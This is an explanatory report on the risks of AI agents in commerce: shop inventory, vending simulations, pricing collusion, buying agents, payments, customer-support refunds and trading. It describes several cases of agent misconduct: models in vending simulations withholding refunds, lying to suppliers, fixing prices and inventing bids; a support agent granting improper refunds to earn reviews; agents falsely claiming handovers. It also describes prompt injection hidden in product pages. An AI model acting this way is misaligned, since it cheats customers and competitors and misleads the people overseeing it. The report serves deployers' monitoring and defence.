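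To catch these errors, a deployer can divide the stock of each product by its weekly sales. A shop with 600 candles that sells 15 a week has 40 weeks' supply, so it should hold any order for more until someone has checked it. Ordering too little is harder to spot because a product that is out of stock and one that nobody wants both show no sales, so the shop should record how many hours each product was out of stock. Neither measure would have helped the drinks maker if the software's stock count was wrong, so someone also has to count the cans in the warehouse occasionally.

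### Profit by improper means

Claudius was too nice to make money, but some later models have not been nice, at least in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and deals with problems such as dishonest suppliers. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

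Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average. According to Claude World's summary, some of this came from not paying refunds. At the end of the year, the model listed this as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents sell at the same location and can email each other. Opus 4.8 agreed with its rivals to fix prices and raised its prices for its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that charged less than agreed. Andon Labs still considered the model an improvement because it found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models.

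The next model, Claude Fable 5, was worse again. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only agent in five Arena runs to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

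The agents don't always keep their agreements. In a vending-machine contest in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was buying drinks at $1.50 and persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol gave up one cent of profit per bottle to win the customers who pick the cheapest machine. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, while Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

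These results may not carry over to a real shop, because the models often know that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation, and a model that knows it can't hurt anybody may behave differently when it can. The score also rewards only money. But a deployer who tells an agent to maximise profit gives it much the same goal, and the agent can't be certain whether it is in a simulation. Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" but later fixed prices in the same run, so it seems unwise to rely on the model's own objections.

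Profit is a poor sign of good conduct here because this kind of misconduct increases it. A shop would have to compare the refunds its agent promised with those the payment system sent, and check whether complaints ended with a payment or were closed without one. It could also take a sample of the rival quotes the agent mentioned in emails to suppliers and check that the documents exist. A pricing agent rarely has a good reason to write to a competitor, so a single message should be enough to start an investigation.

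### High prices without an agreement

Blocking those emails may not be enough, because pricing software can reach high prices without communication. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using programs much simpler than language models.

They simulated a market in which two programs sold similar products and repeatedly chose a price from a list of 15. Each program used a method called Q-learning. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible price, given what both sellers had charged last time. Usually it chose the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tried one at random. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

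**new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)**

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. The formula has no term for cooperation, and the programs couldn't send messages.

The researchers measured the outcome as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

**Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

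If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $150 in a perfect cartel, a seller that earns $140 has a Δ of 80%. The programs typically reached between 70% and 90%.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices rose to about their earlier level. Like members of a cartel, the programs had learned not to undercut each other, because doing so would start a short price war that cost more than it gained.

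Researchers dispute whether this could happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a shop that changes its prices once a day would take about 1,370 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that programs that learn this slowly pose much of a threat. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but real competitors might not behave like the simulated ones. Prices also depend on how the programs are designed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, found that prices were much lower when the programs also learned from what they would have earned at prices they hadn't charged.

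The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad et al. (2024) found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. This is consistent with the programs learning not to undercut each other. However, the researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

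The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could read past prices and sales and leave notes for themselves. They reached prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude. The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Prices were higher when agents were told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and lower when they were reminded that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. The agents' notes often warned against price wars, and the researchers found that this concern helped keep prices up.

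So a manager could unknowingly raise prices across a market with a harmless-looking sentence in a prompt. This may be legal. American and European competition law bans agreements to fix prices but generally allows a company to watch its rivals and decide on its own to keep prices high, and the programs in these experiments made no detectable agreement. The agents in Andon Labs' simulations did agree to fix prices, by email, and a company would have trouble arguing that emails its agent sent weren't its own.

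A deployer can look for this by testing a lower price. Suppose a shop sells 100 kettles a day at $60 and makes a profit of $1,800. It tries $57 on randomly chosen days, sells 130 and makes $1,950. If the agent sees these results and still keeps returning to $60, it may be holding the price up to avoid a response from competitors, or it may just be wrong. Opus 4.8 kept the price of its Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped, and justified this as "premium positioning". The shop would want to know about either problem, and the agent's notes might show which one it has.

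### When the agent is the buyer

Resisting sellers is no easier for a buyer's agent than resisting customers is for a seller's agent. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the model before it, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". The older model also negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading its buying agent to the latest model will make it a better buyer.

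Sellers can also attack the agent directly through prompt injection, because they write the product pages it has to read. For example, someone selling a kettle might add text telling AI shoppers that it meets all the buyer's requirements and that they should stop searching. The text could be white on a white background so that a person wouldn't see it.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested how well agents buy from other agents in a simulated market. The market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent received a request, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid for one. Because the researchers had invented the customers, they knew how much each one valued a purchase and could calculate the best possible result.

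The strongest models came close to that result when the search gave them a good short list, but did much worse under realistic search conditions. Every model tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. If real buying agents behave this way, sellers will spend their money on fast replies.

Some of the simulated businesses also cheated, with fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, while GPT-4o was so vulnerable to prompt injection that it sent all its payments to the cheating businesses. This difference is a reason to test the model that will do the buying, using pages that contain planted instructions, although both models are now old and newer ones may resist better.

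If a company's buying agent is taking the first offer, its records will show only one or two offers considered per purchase, or a large share of orders going to whichever seller answered first. Prompt injection is harder to detect, but the company can compare each price with the cheapest offer that met the requirements and read the agent's stated reasons when the gap is large. Reasons that repeat the seller's wording are suspicious. The company can check for fraudulent suppliers as accountants already do, by matching every payment to an order and a delivery, and the $9,000 membership would have had no delivery to match.

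### How an agent pays, and who bears the loss

A buyer could simply give an agent a credit card number, but then anyone who tricked the agent could use the whole credit limit. Payment companies have developed a safer method, which works roughly like this:

1. The buyer states what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission ends.
2. A payment company issues a token, a code that stands in for the card number and works only within those limits.
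3. The agent gives the token to the seller, who uses it to request payment.
4. The payment company checks the limits and either makes the payment or refuses it.

The payment company Stripe developed tokens for purchases in ChatGPT that are restricted to a particular seller, amount and period. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds a signed record of what the buyer authorised. The buyer signs the final basket if she is present; otherwise she signs instructions in advance, and the agent acts on those.

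A $100 limit stops the agent from spending $600, but the agent can still spend $60 on a kettle with the wrong plug. The signed record will then show that she authorised a kettle for up to $100.

Liability for a card payment depends mostly on whether the cardholder authorised it. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But that limit doesn't cover use by someone she gave authority to, and a buyer who lets an agent pay with her card has given it that authority. Most American states also have a law under which software can form a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. The buyer will therefore usually bear the loss from a wrong purchase, unless the seller takes the goods back. She is in a much better position if a thief steals the agent's payment token and uses it, because she didn't authorise that payment.

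Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether the mistake was theirs or their agent's. The right excludes some goods, such as food that spoils and items made to order. It also doesn't cover businesses, so a café that lets an agent order its supplies can't use it to return a mistaken order.

A buyer could instead try to recover the money from whoever caused the mistake. A seller who planted instructions on a product page has probably committed fraud, but the buyer would have to find the seller and prove what the page contained at the time, so the agent should save a copy of every page it relies on. Claims against the company that supplied the agent depend largely on its contract, which tends to limit the supplier's liability. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software,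 but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't compensate a buyer who has only lost money on the wrong product.

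## Agents that answer customers and grant refunds

An agent that handles customer complaints can fail by stating a policy that doesn't exist, granting something the policy forbids, refusing something the policy requires, or keeping a case that a person should handle. The hypothetical shop's loss of $2,400 a day includes only refunds that its policy forbids. The other failures drive customers away or end in disputes, so they are harder to find in the accounts.

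| Failure | What can reveal it | Why it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a policy that doesn't exist | Complaints that mention a rule nobody at the shop recognises | Most customers believe the answer |
| Granting what the policy forbids | An unusual refund rate for one customer | The customer is happy |
| Refusing what the policy requires | Complaints, and refusals that a clerk later reverses | Many customers give up |
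| Failing to hand over a case | The same customer writing again about the same problem | A customer who gives up looks like a solved case |

### Finding the silent failures

Of the agent's errors, wrongly paid refunds are the hardest to notice. If a typical customer gets a refund on one order in 20, the shop should look at anyone who got refunds on six of her last eight, though she may just have been unlucky. A fraudster can open a new account for every claim, so the shop should also group refunds by payment card and delivery address. Neither check catches a one-off wrong payment to an honest customer, so a clerk still has to recheck a random sample of decisions.

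Wrong refusals are easier to notice but also easy to undercount. If the agent wrongly refuses 20 people a day and five of them complain until a clerk reverses the decision, a manager who counts only reversals will miss the other 15.

A deployer can also give an agent a reason to refuse refunds. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which the policy entitles a customer to a refund on her card, but the agent's private instructions count card refunds against its performance. Some versions of the instructions give the agent a business objective without mentioning deception, while others include sample replies that mislead the customer about why she is being offered only store credit. Few companies would write the sample replies, but a manager trying to cut costs could easily write the objective. A customer who accepts store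 credit because she believes she has no choice won't complain, so the shop should check how often the agent gives store credit when the policy entitles the customer to a card refund.

Companies often judge support agents by containment, the share of conversations that end without a human employee stepping in. This measure counts a customer who gave up as a success. If an agent handles 1,000 conversations alone, and 150 of those customers write again about the same problem within a week, the agent solved at most 850 of the problems the first time.

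A conversation may have gone wrong even if the agent transferred it to a person. *CARE* (2026), a paper on improving support agents already in use, examines a real conversation in which a customer told the agent it had the wrong order. The agent acknowledged the correction, but the confirmation card it displayed still listed the old order. The customer confirmed the card, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a person before anyone had checked the right order. In a log that recorded only the transfer, this would look like a proper escalation.

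An agent may also tell a customer that it has passed on a request when it hasn't. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the agent fails if it promises the money or claims to have passed the request to the finance department. In another task, the company instructs the agent never to admit that it has denied a refund and to say that the finance department is reviewing the request. The customer then waits instead of complaining. A shop can catch these false claims by checking that every handover its agent mentions has a matching open case.

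### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a policy that didn't exist. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided the case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied within days and spent months asking for the fare difference. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the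 airline still didn't pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and relied on terms in its tariff, which sets out its contract with passengers.

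Rivers decided the case on the ground of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that a company has a duty to take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information, whether on an ordinary page or through a chatbot, and that Air Canada hadn't shown it took such care. He saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price. The tariff argument failed because the airline never supplied the relevant part of the tariff.

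Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and he used a total of C$1,630.36.

The decision on Moffatt's claim against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, as the law firm Lerners LLP notes, and Business Law Today points out that its ruling is not a court decision. Other judges will probably still accept the ruling's central point, that a company is responsible for the information on its own website. But a company that submitted its contract as evidence, or displayed a clear warning beside the chatbot, might do better than Air Canada. The decision also gives no guidance on how much testing counts as reasonable care, because the airline supplied no information about how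 its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Air Canada acknowledged the problem 89 days after the conversation, and only because a customer had kept a screenshot and persisted. For a deployer, that delay is more worrying than the sum awarded, because if 1,000 customers had relied on the same answer and lost the same amount, the damages would have been about C$650,000. A shop can look for such errors by asking its agent common policy questions every week, in several wordings, and comparing the answers with the written policy.

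### Cursor's invented login policy

A false policy can also hide a fault in the product. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that it was logging them out when they switched between devices. When they asked why, an AI system replied in an email signed "Sam" that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which the system had made up (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

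A user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, the story spread quickly among programmers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. According to eWeek, he later traced the logouts to a security update. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which summarises a report by The Register, attributes them to a bug in how the software managed sessions.

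Customers were reporting a bug, and the agent told them it was intentional. A human clerk who didn't recognise the problem might have asked an engineer, but the agent's confident answer gave nobody a reason to ask, so the company lost an early warning as well as some customers. One remedy is to make the agent cite a passage of the written policy for each rule it states, have ordinary software check that the passage exists, and send the case to a person if it doesn't. This would catch invented policies, but not misreadings of real ones. The shop should also count questions by topic, because a sudden rise in login questions probably means something has broken.

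Truell promised afterwards to label AI-written replies. A label would have made customers more sceptical of the answer but wouldn't have corrected it. Cursor kept using AI for support. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to Truell in December 2025, the help desk handled 80% of support tickets from Cursor's own employees. Unlike customers, employees can ask a colleague when an answer looks wrong.

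### An agent that learned to be generous

An agent can also start well and get worse. In early 2026 IBM described such a case to CNBC, apparently without naming the company that ran the agent. A customer persuaded a support agent to grant a refund and later left a positive public review. The agent then began granting refunds outside the policy to get more good reviews.

Customer reviews can change how an agent behaves only if they reach it, perhaps through notes it keeps on past cases or a score the company uses to adjust it. Suppose 10% of customers who get a refund leave five stars, but only 1% of those who are refused do. An agent that learns from reviews will conclude that it should grant refunds, whether or not the policy allows them. Those refunds then lead to more five-star reviews, which seem to confirm the conclusion.

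*MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how memory can cause agents to make mistakes, includes similar ones. An agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels may also give them to customers who signed for their parcels. It may use small refunds to end arguments, which rewards people who make false claims. Memory can also make an agent too strict. For example, after reading forum posts about dishonest customers, it may start automatically refusing anyone who returns a lot of goods.

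Customer ratings won't alert a shop that its agent is becoming too generous, because more generous refunds raise ratings. The daily refund total is only slightly better. If wrong payments in the hypothetical shop rose from 2% of requests to 3%, the 20 extra a day could go unnoticed in a busy week. A better test is to keep 200 old requests with known correct outcomes and run the agent on them every week, with its current notes but no access to real payments. Because the requests stay the same, a rise from 120 approvals in March to 135 in May would mean the agent has changed. The shop can then clear the notes and rerun the test to see whether they caused the change.

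### Testing with simulated customers

Researchers test support agents in much the same way, but with whole conversations. The best-known test is τ-bench, which the software company Sierra introduced in 2024. It has four parts:

1. The researchers write a policy for an imaginary shop or airline and fill a database with customers and orders.
2. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as to return a kettle but keep the toaster from the same order.
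3. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and uses tools that change the database.
4. At the end, ordinary software compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks for any information that the agent had to give the customer.

An agent therefore fails if it refunds the toaster, however well it apologises. In τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, the customer can act too. For example, a customer of a fictional phone company might have to change a setting on her phone, so the agent must explain what to do and find out whether it worked.

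Checking the final database can misgrade an agent. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct final database is often the same as the original, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The check can also reject a good answer. In one τ²-bench task, the policy bars changes to the cheapest tickets, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 got round this by upgrading the ticket, which the policy allowed, and then changing the flight. The test counted this as a failure, though a real airline might have welcomed the workaround or objected to it, depending on why it had the rule.

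Checking the database also won't catch every false statement. If an agent promises a refund but never issues it, the records don't change. A shop that builds its own test should check the agent's messages too, as in the tasks with the imaginary handovers to Finance.

### Succeeding every time

Running each test once isn't enough, because an agent may answer the same question differently the next time. In an extreme case from 2024, New York's official chatbot for businesses answered the same question about tenants with housing subsidies 11 times and was right once, according to the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*.

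τ-bench therefore introduced **pass^k**, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, then **pass^k = p^k**, the same formula as for getting every step of a task right.

With *p* at 90% and eight attempts, pass^k is 0.9⁸, or 43%. This is roughly the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, would be almost 100%. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but pass^k suits a support desk better because customers who need a refund don't get eight attempts.

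In practice, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate how many of the possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

**estimated pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)**

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If nine of ten runs succeed and *k* is eight, the estimate is 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. That is well below 43% because an estimate from a single task is rough, and the researchers average over many tasks.

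Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they handle each task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, is 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find the kind of request it gets wrong and send those requests to a clerk.

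Scores have risen a great deal since τ-bench came out in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o then completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the retail tasks. On τ²-bench's phone-company tasks, OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Anthropic reported 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 got 91.9% on the retail tasks, which are closer to a shop's work. These three scores are the companies' own results for single attempts. If Opus 4.6 had the same chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 on them would be about 51%. Both models have since had successors.

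A harder test from Sierra gave much lower scores. In τ-Knowledge, published in March 2026, an agent for an imaginary bank has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents before it can act. The best score at publication was about 25.5% on a single attempt. Newer models have presumably improved on that, but the gap suggests that a high score with a short policy is weak evidence that an agent will do well at a company whose rules are scattered across hundreds of pages. A company can test an agent on its own rules by running it eight times on each of 100 past cases, with the company's real documents and a copy of its database.

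### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024 the Swedish payment company Klarna announced that an assistant based on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents, according to *Бекон в мороженом, ругань с ботами и $100 млрд убытка* on the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Klarna also claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

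These figures are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people at 160 hours each. The figure of 700 makes sense if human agents handle nearly four chats at once, or if the assistant's conversations were much easier than average. If they were easier, comparing two minutes with 11 is misleading, because people would have handled them quickly too. The drop in repeat inquiries is more informative, but it may partly reflect customers who gave up. Klarna's headline figures also omitted how often the assistant gave a wrong answer or refused something a customer was entitled to.

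In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that the company was hiring people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). According to Lenta.ru, he said that cost had become the main consideration in organising support, and customers had complained about soulless answers and about being unable to reach a person. Klarna promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person. It gave up on fully replacing its support staff but kept the AI assistant, which still handles two-thirds of inquiries.

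Australia's Commonwealth Bank reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 support jobs because a voice bot had taken over much of the work. Employees said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting managers on the phones. In August the bank apologised and offered the 45 their jobs back. It could have seen the problem before the announcement by tracking how many calls reached staff each day.

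Such reversals seem to be common, though the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a 2026 survey for the communications company Sinch in which 74% of businesses had shut down or scaled back a customer-service agent. The share was 81% among businesses that said their safeguards were fully mature. Sinch attributes the higher share to better monitoring, which lets companies notice failures sooner. This is plausible, and it implies that some companies that have never withdrawn an agent may have missed its failures. Qualtrics' October 2025 press release, *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, reports that nearly one in five people who had used AI customer service saw no benefit. That group may include customers who were rightly refused a refund, so the figure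 isn't quite a failure rate.

There seems to be little independent evidence from 2026 that agents working alone have improved service. In the Sinch survey, 36% of businesses gave customer satisfaction as a reason for using agents, but that only shows what they hoped for. The strongest evidence of improvement is older and concerns AI that advises a person. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that, among 5,172 support workers, those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The workers could ignore the assistant's suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to an agent that replies and grants refunds by itself. A company could test whether such an agent improves service by sending a random tenth of new conversations straight to people and comparing the share of customers in each group who had to write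 again. Choosing the tenth at random would keep either group from having easier cases.

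## Agents that trade with real money

An order to buy shares can become binding within a second of leaving the broker, whereas a shop can hold a refund until the evening and still cancel it.

### From signal to settlement

Suppose a customer of the American broker Robinhood tells an agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price drops at least 2% in a day. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives a nearly identical instruction as an example. Each order goes through six steps.

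1. The agent asks for the latest price and the previous day's closing price. The stock closed at $50 and now costs $48.90, a drop of 2.2%. This is the signal.
2. The model compares the drop with the instruction, decides to buy and asks for a tool that places an order.
3. If the customer requires approval, the order waits until she accepts or rejects it.
4. The broker's software runs a risk check. It looks at whether the account has enough money, for example, and whether the stock is open for trading.
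5. The broker sends the order to an exchange or a trading firm, which matches it with a seller. The trade is now binding.
6. On the next business day, in the United States, the shares and the money change hands. This is settlement.

According to the list of tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an agent can cancel an order only while it is still open. An order to buy at no more than $45 may stay open for hours while the price is higher. An order to buy at the current price usually goes through almost at once, so the last practical chance to stop it is the broker's risk check. Once an order goes through, the trade is binding, even before it settles. Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, but only under narrow rules. Otherwise the customer can only sell the shares at whatever price she can get.

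### Knight Capital

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 shows how important the risk check is. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

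In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, an on/off setting that used to switch on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work, so the flag still started Power Peg on that server.

Knight's systems gave a warning before any harm was done. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, they sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

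Before the opening, Knight had also received the 212 customer orders that set off Power Peg. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending new orders for them because the counter that should have stopped it was gone. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. While looking for the cause, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

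Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It announced a loss of about $440 million the next day, and many accounts still repeat that early figure. According to the SEC's order, published 14 months later, the final loss was over $460 million.

### The rule that Knight broke

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers that send orders to the market to have automatic controls. These must block any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, and any order that appears to be a mistake because of its price or size or because it duplicates another. Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

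Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares began to pile up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

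The firm had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it left test data in a live system over a weekend and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. Its chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

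The rule applies to any broker that sends orders to the market, so it also covers orders from AI agents. Its checks should stop orders that the customer can't pay for or that look like duplicates. They won't stop a $100 order for shares in the wrong company, because it looks normal.

### What carries over to language models

Power Peg wasn't a language model, but most of what went wrong around it could also go wrong around one.

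| At Knight | A similar fault with a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Old code stayed on the servers and could still run | The agent still has access to a trading tool that it no longer needs |
| The same flag had different effects on different servers | An updated tool expects a number of shares, but the prompt still gives dollars |
| SMARS wasn't told that orders were complete | A confirmation gets lost, so the agent places the order again |
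| Staff didn't read 97 warning emails | The customer ignores notifications about trades |
| Removing the new code spread the fault | The deployer goes back to an old prompt that doesn't fit the current tools |

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders coming in. A deployer can build such a check for an agent in ordinary software. If the customer wants 100 shares, the software counts the shares bought and blocks any order that would bring the total above 100.

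A language model that needs five seconds for each decision can send only 540 orders in 45 minutes, rather than millions. It could still do a lot of damage if those orders were large, or if it set up an ordinary program that trades much faster than the model can.

Power Peg failed the same way every time, so a single test in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. A trading agent needs repeated tests because, like a support agent, it can behave differently from one run to the next.

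### Trading agents for ordinary customers

In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a trading account. At first the agents could trade only stocks, and Robinhood notified customers of every trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app, so customers no longer have to connect an outside one. Customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

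Robinhood says customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents by then, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Agents can also use the tools to look up prices and account balances, although Roberts describes all these uses as transactions. The average is about 200 uses per account per day, and most are presumably not trades.

The main safeguard is a separate account. An agent can trade only with what the customer puts there, so if she deposits $2,000 and the agent uses only that money to buy shares, she can't lose more than $2,000. An outside agent can still read all her Robinhood accounts, including her holdings and past orders, so the separate account doesn't protect her privacy if someone takes control of the agent through prompt injection.

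Borrowing weakens the limit. If the customer invests $2,000 of her own money and $2,000 borrowed from the broker, a 30% drop in her shares would cost her $1,200, or 60% of her deposit. When Robinhood tested its in-app agent on employees, its *AI Agent Agreement* warned that agents in accounts with borrowing could lose more than the initial investment. Agents at Public, a rival broker, borrow by default if the customer's account allows it, though she can turn this off.

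In its May announcement, Robinhood (2026) offered manual approvals as an opt-in feature. For its in-app agents, approval of each trade is now on by default, though customers can turn it off. Finder, a comparison site, reports that this feature was still being rolled out for outside agents.

Robinhood also gives customers a reason to turn approval off. It plans to offer "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can carry out around the clock. Its examples include a strategy that runs while the customer is asleep and unable to approve trades. A broker that made approval mandatory for every order would be safer but couldn't offer unattended overnight trading.

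Under the employee-test terms, pausing the agent prevents new orders but doesn't cancel those Robinhood has already received. The public terms may differ, but a customer in a hurry should assume she has to cancel the agent's open orders separately.

Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says that the customer assumes all risk for her agent's orders and is responsible for monitoring the agent, though it also warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood's support staff can compare what she asked for with what the agent did, which should at least help to settle what happened. Roberts reports that Robinhood likens an agent's suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend, and that it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong.

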